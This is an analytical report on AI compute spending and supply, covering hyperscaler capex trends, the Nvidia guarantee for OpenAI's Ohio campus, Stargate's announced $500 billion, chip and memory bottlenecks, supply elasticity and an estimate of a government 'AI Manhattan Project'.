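The Ohio guarantee shows why it matters whether money is committed or only under discussion. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion in financing for chips. The contract Nvidia signed three weeks later covers $105 billion and 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. Both versions come to about $25 billion per gigawatt, so the total fell because the contract covers much less capacity. Counting the July figure as committed would have overstated the guarantee by a factor of 2.4, even without the chip financing.

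Double counting happens because the same money passes through several companies' accounts. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer signs a five-year, $30 billion contract with a cloud company, which spends $20 billion on a data center, including $12 billion on chips from the original chipmaker. The four announcements add up to $72 billion, but only $20 billion is spent on the data center, including the chips.

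Actual announcements overlap in the same way. Nvidia expects up to $200 billion in revenue from the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio and about $600 billion from OpenAI in total through 2030. The larger figure includes the smaller one, and the $105 billion guarantee supports the buildings for the same chips. Using the capex of whichever company owns the equipment avoids double counting. It also counts rented capacity only once, since a cloud company's capex already includes the machines it rents to an AI developer or another cloud company.

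Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier helps its customers buy its own products. Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular. The dispute matters more to investors than for measuring compute, because a chip works equally well whoever lent the money for it. It becomes important if demand falls, because Nvidia would lose sales just when its customers were most likely to default on the leases it has guaranteed.

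Alphabet is a useful guide to how capex splits between computers and buildings. About 60% of its planned 2026 spending is for servers and 40% for data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). UDN's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects AI servers to make up about 75% of the value of all servers in 2026. Multiplying 60% by 75% gives about 45% of capex for AI servers.

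We can check this against totals from TrendForce, which expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026. 45% of that is $431 billion. TrendForce estimates that AI server sales to all buyers will total $479 billion, which would leave $48 billion for everyone else, including Tesla, the cloud company CoreWeave and governments. That seems a bit low, so 45% may be slightly too high for the nine companies, but it is good enough for a first estimate. Some of the money also pays for higher component prices rather than more hardware. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) estimates that this accounts for about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending.

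Deals and payments can come before the compute they fund, so their timing can mislead. OpenAI's leases in Ohio last 20 years and the first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, so the deal adds no compute in 2026 or 2027. TrendForce says that some component makers now require customers to pay in advance. These payments count as spending earlier than they used to, which makes capex appear to grow faster than deliveries.

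### Stargate's $500 billion

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced that Stargate would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The procedure gives a much smaller figure:

- **Status.** By September 2025 OpenAI said it had plans for nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and over $400 billion of investment within three years. These were plans and contracts, not spending.
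- **Double counting.** OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, worth more than $300 billion over five years, is part of that total. So are the chips that Oracle buys to fulfil it.
- **Buildings.** If 60% goes to servers, as at Alphabet, $500 billion buys $300 billion worth.
- **Timing.** Spread evenly over four years, this is $75 billion of servers a year.

Stargate's construction has been slower than the announced pace of $500 billion over four years. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the complete campus would cost about $46 billion, or 9% of the announced sum. If Stargate's other sites together had reached the same size by late 2026, the venture would have spent less than a fifth of the $500 billion in nearly half of the four years.

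The initial $100 billion can't have become working compute in the first year either. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents from all its suppliers, worth about $17 billion at late-2025 prices. If chips are half the cost of a data center, the whole infrastructure was worth about $35 billion. It may have cost up to twice as much, because some of the chips dated from when computing power was more expensive, but $70 billion is still less than $100 billion.

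Even the full amount would have been a modest departure from the trend. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capex at $241 billion in 2024. At the recent growth rate of 1.7 times a year, capex would have been $410 billion in 2025. An extra $125 billion would have raised that by 30%, equivalent to half a year of growth. On the same trend, capex would reach $2 trillion in 2028, when an extra $125 billion would put spending only about 0.1 years ahead. Actual capex in 2025 was $416 billion, almost exactly on trend. That total excludes some of Stargate's spending because SoftBank and private developers are paying for it, but there is no sign that the announcement caused a jump.

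The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's capacity to make AI chips, and that it might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Stargate at least had named investors and a schedule, but this plan was reported from private talks, and nobody announced a commitment to pay for it. A forecaster in 2024 should therefore have counted it as zero at the first step.

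However, the number was less absurd than it seemed. Vanguard's figures for hyperscaler capex from 2024 to 2030, which include analysts' consensus forecasts for the later years, add up to about $6 trillion. This money is mainly for data centers and the equipment in them, whereas Altman wanted to expand chip production. Still, ordinary corporate budgets may supply trillions of dollars over seven years without any single dramatic inflow.

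### Was 2026 a jump?

The five companies spent $230.4 billion on capex in their latest quarter, 2.18 times the $105.8 billion they spent a year earlier. Vanguard puts hyperscalers' total capex for 2026 at $777 billion, 1.87 times the 2025 figure, although some of the 2026 total must still be an estimate.

How surprising this was depends on what someone expected. In Vanguard's data, spending grew by an average factor of 1.34 a year from 2020 to 2025, which is slower than the recent trend because spending stagnated in 2023.

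An inflow can also be compared with published forecasts, though these may change quickly, as TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 did. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) predicted that capital spending by eight large cloud service providers (CSPs) would grow 24%. A month later, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised this to 40%. The forecast rose to 61% in February 2026, in *Top Eight CSPs’ CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026* (2026), and to 79% in May, when TrendForce added the Chinese company ByteDance to the group. By October it had reached 106%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

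The table applies the formula for exponential trends to each of these baselines.

| Baseline | Expected growth | Latest figure | Excess | Years ahead at the expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's average for 2020–2025 | 1.34× | 1.87× | 1.40× | 1.1 |
| Recent trend, full year | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.10× | 0.2 |
| Recent trend, latest quarter | 1.7× | 2.18× | 1.28× | 0.5 |
| TrendForce, October 2025 | 1.24× | 2.06× | 1.66× | 2.4 |
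| TrendForce, November 2025 | 1.40× | 2.06× | 1.47× | 1.1 |
| TrendForce, February 2026 | 1.61× | 2.06× | 1.28× | 0.5 |

None of these comes close to a ten-year discontinuity. The largest lead, 2.4 years, is mostly the result of a poor forecast. TrendForce expected growth of only 24% after a year in which spending had risen by more than 60%. At the recent trend rate of 1.7 times a year, the same excess equals slightly less than one year of growth. Extending the recent trend in October 2025 would have given a much better forecast than the professionals made.

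Stock market analysts made the same mistake. A Barron's analysis published in Mint covers more than a decade of forecasts for the same five companies. Analysts have raised their estimates of fiscal 2027 capex by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with an average of 33% over the past decade. The increase is 266% for Alphabet, from $82 billion to $301 billion, and 78% for Microsoft. The average revision nearly triples the original estimate, which is equivalent to about two years of growth at the trend rate. This is good evidence that the spending surprised analysts, but weaker evidence of a break in the trend, because they usually forecast too little growth even in normal years.

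A more convincing break happened earlier. In Vanguard's data, capex grew by a factor of only 1.17 a year from 2020 to 2023, then by 1.71 a year from 2023 to 2026. Spending in 2026 was about 7.5 years ahead of where the 2020–2023 trend would have put it. The baseline is short, but the lead built up over three years, which makes this a trend break rather than a one-time jump, and 2026 mostly continued the new trend. Annual growth rose from a factor of 1.56 in 2024 to 1.73 in 2025 and 1.87 in 2026. The trend may still be steepening, but three points are too few to tell.

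Companies report capital spending in different ways, so their figures need checking before they go into a calculation like this. The best measure is the line for purchases of property and equipment in the cash flow statement, which American companies file every quarter. The capex figures in press releases may be broader. Meta's $34.9 billion for the third quarter, for example, includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so "2026" can refer to different twelve-month periods. That difference may explain why TrendForce gave Microsoft's planned spending as $190 billion in May and EconoTimes gave about $170 billion in October.

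Plans for the year also include money that companies haven't spent yet. Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan at $195–205 billion. Rijo calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) that the company would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet that plan. That is 23–42% more than in the third quarter. A shortfall would not necessarily mean that Alphabet had cut its plans, because a late delivery can move a payment into January.

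Forecasts for 2027 are further apart. TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, a rise of 60%. The consensus in Vanguard's data is about $1.1 trillion for the hyperscalers, a rise of about 40%, followed by almost no growth until 2030. If capex kept growing by a factor of 1.7 each year, it would reach $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than five times the consensus. Such growth would require far more outside finance, so a slowdown before 2030 is very likely. However, analysts have underestimated capex so often that the consensus is a poor guide to when the slowdown will start.

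### When the money stops

A sudden withdrawal of finance would push compute below its trend, and the effect can be sized in the same way. The five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operating cash in the latest quarter. If they could no longer raise money or draw on reserves, but pooled their operating cash, their spending would fall by 14%, to $198.6 billion. This would still be nearly twice what they spent a year earlier. The actual fall would be somewhat larger, because Microsoft would not share its surplus with the others. If Alphabet could still draw on its reserves, it would not have to cut spending at once, since its shortfall in the quarter was $9.1 billion and it had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

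Continued growth depends much more on outside money. At the trend rate, the five companies would spend $392 billion in the same quarter of 2027. If their operating cash grew by 33%, as Amazon's did, it would provide $264 billion. They would need another $128 billion from outside, four times as much as in 2026. The 33% assumption may be optimistic. Alphabet's operating cash was lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine. Growth could therefore slow well before investors withdraw their money, if they refuse to provide several times as much each year.

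*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites one analyst's estimate that the gap for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will be $600 billion through 2028, out of $1.8 trillion of capex. The $1.8 trillion looks too low if the period starts in 2026, because the four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion that year, which would leave less than $550 billion a year for 2027 and 2028.

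Lenders have become a little more cautious. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, so its price reflects how risky investors think the borrower is. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, quoted in The Next Web, noted that the annual price of five-year protection on Nvidia's debt rose from a very low 0.40% to 0.82% after the July reports about its guarantees. If Nvidia's borrowing costs rose by the same amount, $10 billion of new debt would cost it an extra $42 million a year, which is too little to make anyone cancel a data center. It would do more damage if lenders refused to lend to weaker borrowers, such as AI developers and small cloud companies, which have less operating cash to fall back on.

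Investors are more worried than one would expect from the credit figures. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months (CNA, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*), up from 30% in October (Globes, *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*). A record net 38% said that companies were investing too much, and 31% named a credit crisis at a hyperscaler as the biggest risk to markets.

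The condition in the survey question is easy to meet, because one small cut by one company is enough. If the five companies decided independently and each had a 14% chance of announcing a cut, it would be more likely than not that at least one would do so. In October, Microsoft had lowered its 2026 estimate from $175 billion to about $170 billion, which changed the combined plans of the four largest spenders by less than 1%.

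Fund managers also have a poor record on this question. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reported in November 2025 that a majority of them already thought companies were overinvesting, and quarterly spending then doubled. Some large banks disagree with them. Morgan Stanley's strategists said the AI boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Customers didn't seem to be pulling back either. When PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, none planned to cut their AI budget. But that was before technology shares fell in the autumn. AI developers such as OpenAI, whose contracts support much of the construction, also depend on investors as well as customers.

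A stop would reduce compute less than it reduced spending, because existing chips would keep running. If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 in both 2026 and 2027, the total sold will rise from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 137 million at the end of 2027. If spending on chips instead halves in 2027 while price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the total will reach about 78 million. That is 43% below the trend, or about seven months behind it, but still nearly 50% more than a year earlier, even though the fall in spending would be a disaster for chipmakers and their lenders.

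## How money becomes running chips, and how long it takes

Turning money into computing power takes several industries. A chip factory makes processor dies on wafers, memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. Server makers fit the chips into racks, which go into a building with enough electricity and cooling. The building can go up while the chips are being made, so the wait depends on whichever takes longer. If spending grows faster than chip production or construction can, much of the money goes into higher prices.

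### From wafers to power

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all get their AI processors from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a company like TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two years to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. At that pace, a factory approved at the end of 2026 would start deliveries between late 2029 and late 2031. TSMC estimated in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new generation of manufacturing technology takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume.

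TSMC is already trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* gives opening dates in 2027 for new 3-nanometer factories in Taiwan and Arizona, and 2028 for one in Japan. UDN reports that TSMC has since added another in Taiwan for the first half of 2028, and that it expects to more than double its capacity for the newer 2-nanometer generation in 2027.

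TSMC's earlier decisions determine almost all the capacity that will open in 2027, and new money can do little to increase it. In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports that by October the company was describing the supply of factory equipment as tight. It also expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026. Historically, TSMC's total capacity has grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage each year.

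Memory currently seems to be the tightest constraint. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said she expected prices to rise further in 2027. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least the end of January 2028, and CIO Dive identifies memory as the cause. Micron, one of only three major memory suppliers to Nvidia, said in September that customers had already contracted for over 75% of its output for the next year, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). Memory makers can switch some production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but a large expansion requires new factories, which take years to build.

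In 2024 Epoch AI considered advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory the main limits on AI chip production. Packaging is still scarce, but it is probably easier to expand, because outside firms can do part of the work. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion between Nvidia and the packaging company Amkor, and investments worth billions at its competitor SPIL. Another supplier, Kinsus, plans to increase its capacity to make substrates (the boards on which the dies sit) for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. TSMC has promised its customers enough capacity for CoWoS, its packaging technology, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

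Installing finished servers is much quicker. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its largest customers got their first Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Microsoft (2026) said in April that, in its biggest regions, it had cut the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use by nearly 20% since January.

Buildings and electricity usually take years. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that land, power and an empty building are often two or three years away. The first of nine buildings at the Ohio campus for OpenAI is scheduled to be ready at least a year and a half after Nvidia signed its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Power stations can take longer. Epoch found in 2024 that the most recent American power stations of more than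 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build, and estimated that developers should plan three to five years ahead for a very large new power supply.

In its projection to 2030, Epoch also expected power to limit AI training before chip production did. Chips seem scarcer for now, though power may become the tighter limit before 2030. TSMC considers its customers' finances and electricity supply when it plans capacity, and has sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction. It still finds that demand exceeds what it can make. TSMC and Nvidia have an interest in saying that demand is this strong, but they are also spending their own money on that assumption.

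The rising cost of a data center helps explain why chips have become the limit. Huang estimated that a gigawatt of data center cost about $30 billion five years ago and costs $60 billion now, mostly because each gigawatt holds more expensive hardware. (Epoch's $38 billion is for a typical data center, not one full of Nvidia's latest systems.) At those prices, $120 billion would have paid for four gigawatts then but pays for only two now, so the same inflow of money needs half as much electricity and reaches the limits on chip production sooner.

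### Epoch's argument that growth must slow

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the growth of AI developers' compute would soon slow because of longer lead times. A lead time is the time from the decision to spend money until the equipment works. It depends on the size of the investment, because a small buyer can use what others have built while a very large one needs new factories:

| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
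|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In Epoch's main estimate, the lead time grows by about a year with each of the four tenfold increases between $30 million and $300 billion. However, Epoch writes in its closing remarks that the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months", which implies that the main estimate was eight months. The article doesn't explain the difference.

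Lead times slow the growth of compute only while they are getting longer. If every project takes two years and companies order two years ahead, compute arrives late but grows just as fast. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, was growing 2.2 times a year, which is a tenfold increase every 2.9 years. If each tenfold increase also adds a year to the lead time, the next one takes 3.9 years and growth falls to 1.8 times a year. If it adds eight months, growth falls to 1.9 times a year, and if it adds four months, to 2.0.

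Epoch expects a larger effect because investors are likely to fund growth in stages. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and the compute would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors are therefore likely to scale up by perhaps a factor of ten, see what the products earn, and then decide whether to continue. Longer lead times make them wait longer for the results of each stage, and the delays add up. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch thought longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, which implies average growth of only 1.5 times a year. If OpenAI simply ordered further ahead, the delay would be less than two years.

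The prediction is about a developer's whole stock of compute. Epoch thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that stock, so the size of the latest training run isn't a good test of the prediction.

Data from 2026 show no slowdown yet. Hyperscalers' capex grew faster than in 2025, and Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October was 110% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia expected its smaller cloud customers to increase their capacity from about 3 gigawatts to 8 during the year. In October 2025 Microsoft planned to raise its AI capacity by 80% within its fiscal year and nearly double its data-center footprint in two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Six months later it was on track to double the footprint and had added a gigawatt in a single quarter. Most of these figures describe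 cloud companies rather than AI developers, but the developers rent much of their compute from them.

Investors have also paid for the next stage before seeing the results of the last. Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, and Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Companies may be less patient than Epoch assumed because they can see their revenue grow as soon as each new batch of chips comes online, which tells them whether customers want more computing power before they train and sell a new model.

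Limited factory capacity may still slow growth in 2027. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which is mostly calendar 2027, after roughly doubling in fiscal 2027. In August, its customers' forecasts implied another doubling. If they still do, buyers will get about 12% less than they want. Nvidia's hardware shipments will grow more slowly than its revenue, because part of the 75% will come from price increases. However, customers often ask for more than they need when supplies are short, so the gap is probably smaller than their forecasts imply.

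We would expect this kind of bottleneck if we applied Epoch's table to the whole industry. A developer with $3 billion can buy chips from existing factories when it is the only one expanding. If a hundred companies each spend $3 billion at the same time, they need $300 billion worth of chips, and someone has to build new factories. Nvidia says that every cloud company it supplies is using all of its Nvidia chips, so renting at a large scale is no longer almost immediate either.

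### Colossus in 122 days

The best-known exception to these lead times is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. xAI finished the first phase, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Epoch puts the usual time for a project of this size at one to two years. xAI avoided most of the two slowest steps by moving into an empty factory and using gas turbines for power until the grid could supply enough. The chips came from factories that were already making H100s.

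Colossus is good evidence that a determined developer can install a large number of existing chips within a few months. But it isn't evidence that the whole industry could, because empty factories with enough power nearby are rare, and other customers would have bought the H100s if xAI hadn't. The first phase was also small by current standards. The first part of the Ohio campus will be 25 times as large as that phase, which needed about 170 megawatts based on Epoch's estimate of 1,700 watts per H100, including cooling and other equipment.

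Larger projects have taken longer, but how much longer varies widely. Epoch reported in 2025 that Crusoe aimed to finish Stargate's Abilene campus two years after starting construction, while Meta expected its Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. Companies can open such sites one building at a time, so some of the compute arrives well before the project is complete.

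### How higher prices absorb the money

When buyers have more money than factories have chips, they bid up the price. Supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent, determines how much of the money goes into higher prices. If the elasticity is a constant e, output is proportional to the price raised to the power e. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 + e. If total spending is multiplied by k, then:

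**quantity is multiplied by k^(e/(1+e)), and price by k^(1/(1+e))**

| Supply elasticity | Price if spending doubles | Quantity if spending doubles | Quantity if spending rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.88× | 1.07× | 1.23× |
| 0.5 | 1.59× | 1.26× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× | 3.2× |
| 3 | 1.19× | 1.68× | 5.6× |

Doubling the money spent on chips buys only 26% more of them if the elasticity of supply is 0.5, and 68% more if it is 3. The elasticity depends mainly on how long suppliers have to respond. It may be close to zero over a few months, when they can do little but run existing factories harder, and it is higher over five years, when they can build new ones. A forecaster should therefore use a low elasticity for the first year after an inflow and a higher one later.

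Microsoft gives the clearest figures for 2026. Without the $25 billion that it attributed to higher component prices, the purchases in its April plan of $190 billion for the year would have cost $165 billion, so prices added about 15%. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the growth in Microsoft's capex at around 130%, which means that it bought about twice as much as in 2025. (Microsoft later lowered the $190 billion to about $175 billion, but CFO Dive attributes this to an accounting change that moves some leases out of capex.)

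If this were purely a response to price, the elasticity would be about 5, higher than any in the table. But suppliers had planned much of the increase before prices rose, and would have produced it anyway. Microsoft's forecast for a single quarter implies a much lower elasticity of about 0.7. The company expected capex to rise from $31.9 billion to over $40 billion, and said that roughly $5 billion of the increase came from component prices, so 25% more spending would buy only about 10% more equipment. This estimate is rough because the timing of leases also affects quarterly capex.

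Meta's figures also suggest that elasticity is low in the short run. In the spring it raised its planned 2026 capex from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed most of the increase to component costs, particularly memory (Infocom, 2026). If more than half of an increase in spending goes to higher prices, elasticity is below 1. However, Meta probably raised its budget because prices had already risen, so its case is better evidence of where the extra money went than of how suppliers respond to new demand.

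Other buyers will face the price increases later. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have received notice of increases above 15% for AI servers. Nvidia is absorbing much of the cost for now, so it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. Its costs per $100 of sales would rise from about $25 to $28.50, or 13%. If costs then stopped rising, Nvidia could restore its margin to the planned 72–73% by raising prices about 4%. Nvidia expects memory prices to rise further, so the actual increase could be larger.

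Price increases of this size would offset some of the improvement in chips. If prices rose 15% more than usual, price-performance would grow by a factor of 1.30 a year instead of 1.49. A forecast that converted next year's capex into computing power using the old trend would then be 15% too high.

### What can increase compute quickly

Chipmakers can switch existing production lines to AI chips. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometer generation to the newer 3-nanometer one, and it moves work between three generations of factories as demand changes. Switching lines is much faster than building a factory because the building and most of the machines are already there. When a factory needs major new equipment, Epoch estimates that the process takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for delivery of the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and the time to install them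 and reach a good yield.

Manufacturers could still switch a lot of capacity to AI chips. These accounted for only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025, so taking about one in seven of the others would have doubled the number of AI dies, though extra dies are of little use without extra memory and packaging. Manufacturers haven't had to cut phone production so far. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third. The share from smartphones fell from 22% to 21%, but smartphone revenue still rose 10%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

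AI companies are drawing some memory away from personal computers by bidding up memory prices, which makes computers more expensive, so people buy fewer of them. In April Microsoft expected its Windows revenue from computer makers to fall by a high-teens percentage in the next quarter, and attributed about six percentage points of that fall to memory costs shrinking the market. The memory that would have gone into those computers can go into servers, or memory makers can use the same production lines for high-bandwidth memory.

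Chips that have been made but not yet switched on could also cause a jump. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 4 to 8 million were not yet running. Switching them all on at once would have raised the running total by 25–67%. Most of these chips were probably going through normal delivery and installation, so nobody could have used them immediately. But shortening the average installation time from six months to three would have raised the running total by a third without any extra chips. The faster installation that Nvidia and Microsoft report may therefore have added noticeably to running compute in 2026.

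A much larger reserve of idle chips could build up if power became scarcer than chips. Companies might keep buying chips to keep their place in the queue, and store them until they had power to run them. A new power line or a change in the rules for connecting to the grid could then let them switch on a year's worth of chips within weeks. Anyone who tracks only chip sales would miss this jump, because the sales happened earlier. Such large reserves are less likely while chips are scarcer than power. Nvidia had $32 billion of inventory in July 2026, equal to about four months of its production costs, but this included parts and unfinished products, and the company was preparing to launch Rubin.

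Companies can also reserve capacity in advance. A cloud company with a reservation gets its chips as soon as the factory delivers them, while a newcomer with the same money has to wait or buy someone else's place. In September, less than a quarter of Micron's memory for the next year was still available. Reservations therefore make a sudden increase in computing power easier for one established company but harder for an outsider, unless the outsider is a government with emergency powers to go to the front of the queue.

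### Nvidia's supply commitments as an early indicator

Every quarter, Nvidia reports how much it has promised to buy from its suppliers. These commitments usually cover wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). They therefore give some idea of how much hardware Nvidia will be able to ship. The commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October.

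That is more than a threefold rise in six months, but it doesn't mean Nvidia will ship three times as many chips. Nvidia attributes both increases mainly to memory, and the latest one also to multi-year contracts. Some of the rise also reflects higher prices. Between August and November, Nvidia's commitments grew by 40%, but the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 only from 70% to 75%, which adds about 3% to that year's revenue.

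The delivery schedule is more informative than the total. Nvidia expects to take $69 billion of its purchases by January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later. We can compare the fiscal 2028 figure with the company's own forecast:

- Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion if the last quarter brings in the expected $130 billion.
- Growth of 75% would raise this to about $740 billion in fiscal 2028.
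- With a gross margin of 72–73%, the products would cost Nvidia about $204 billion.

This is almost the same as the $203 billion of purchases Nvidia has committed to for that year. The match is partly a coincidence, since Nvidia will sell some of what it buys in a later year and has some costs that these commitments don't cover. But it suggests that Nvidia has secured most of the supply it needs for its forecast, and that growth much above 75% would require more than its suppliers have promised so far.

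By the same calculation, the $92 billion committed for fiscal 2029 would support revenue of only $335 billion, less than half of the previous year's. Nvidia still has more than a year to place orders, so this doesn't mean it expects sales to collapse. How quickly these commitments rise during 2027 will help forecast the supply of compute. If they reached $400 billion by the end of the year without a further rise in memory prices, that would be a strong sign that supply was about to grow faster than usual.

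TSMC's capex is an even earlier signal, since its new factories take three to five years to reach mass production. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, and analysts forecast $75–90 billion for 2027. If TSMC suddenly doubled its budget, forecasters would have several years to prepare for the extra chips, although equipment installed in existing buildings would add some capacity sooner.

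### An extra $200 billion

Suppose buyers would normally spend $800 billion on AI servers in a year, and a newcomer unexpectedly spends another $200 billion, raising the total by 25%. If the elasticity of supply is 0.5 in the first year, prices rise by 16% and the number of servers sold rises by only 8%. Sales of computing power have recently grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, so an 8% increase is about one month of normal growth.

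The newcomer provides a fifth of the money, so it gets a fifth of the servers, equal to 22% of what the whole market would have bought without it. If the other buyers don't increase their budgets, they get 14% fewer servers than they would have. Nearly two-thirds of the newcomer's servers are therefore ones that other buyers would have bought. The newcomer's compute would jump hugely with little change in the world's total.

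The newcomer also needs somewhere to put the servers. Nvidia estimates its revenue from its latest systems at about $40 billion per gigawatt, so $800 billion would normally fill 20 gigawatts of data centers, but the newcomer's servers need only 4.3 gigawatts. The other buyers receive fewer servers than they planned, which leaves them with about 2.8 gigawatts of empty space that the newcomer might rent. The remaining 1.5 gigawatts of servers may have to wait a year or more for a building, unless the newcomer can repeat several times what xAI did in Memphis.

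If the newcomer keeps spending an extra $200 billion every year, suppliers will eventually expand. With a supply elasticity of 3, and other spending still at $800 billion, the number of servers sold each year would be 18% higher than without the newcomer, and prices only 6% higher. More than three-quarters of the newcomer's servers would be ones that would not otherwise have been sold. But 18% is only about two months of growth at the recent rate. Suppliers will also build the factories only if they believe the spending will last long enough to pay for them.

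## How much a national project could add

A government that treated AI as a wartime project could spend even more on chips than the newcomer in the last example, and could also take control of chips that companies already own. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute such a project could gather in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. They make the most explicit published argument that compute could rise abruptly, although they neither recommend nor predict such a project.

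### Epoch's estimate

Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, puts private companies' chips under one owner, and spends as large a share of GDP as earlier crash programs did at their peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the economy of 2025. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% during the Apollo program, or about $244 billion. Three years of spending at the higher rate gives:

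**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP**

The first factor is the share of the money that goes to hardware. The sum in brackets covers three years of purchases, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers, which implies a price of about $45,000. The run lasts 100 days at 40% utilization, and the final factor of 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers. At the Manhattan Project's rate of spending, the result would be half as large.

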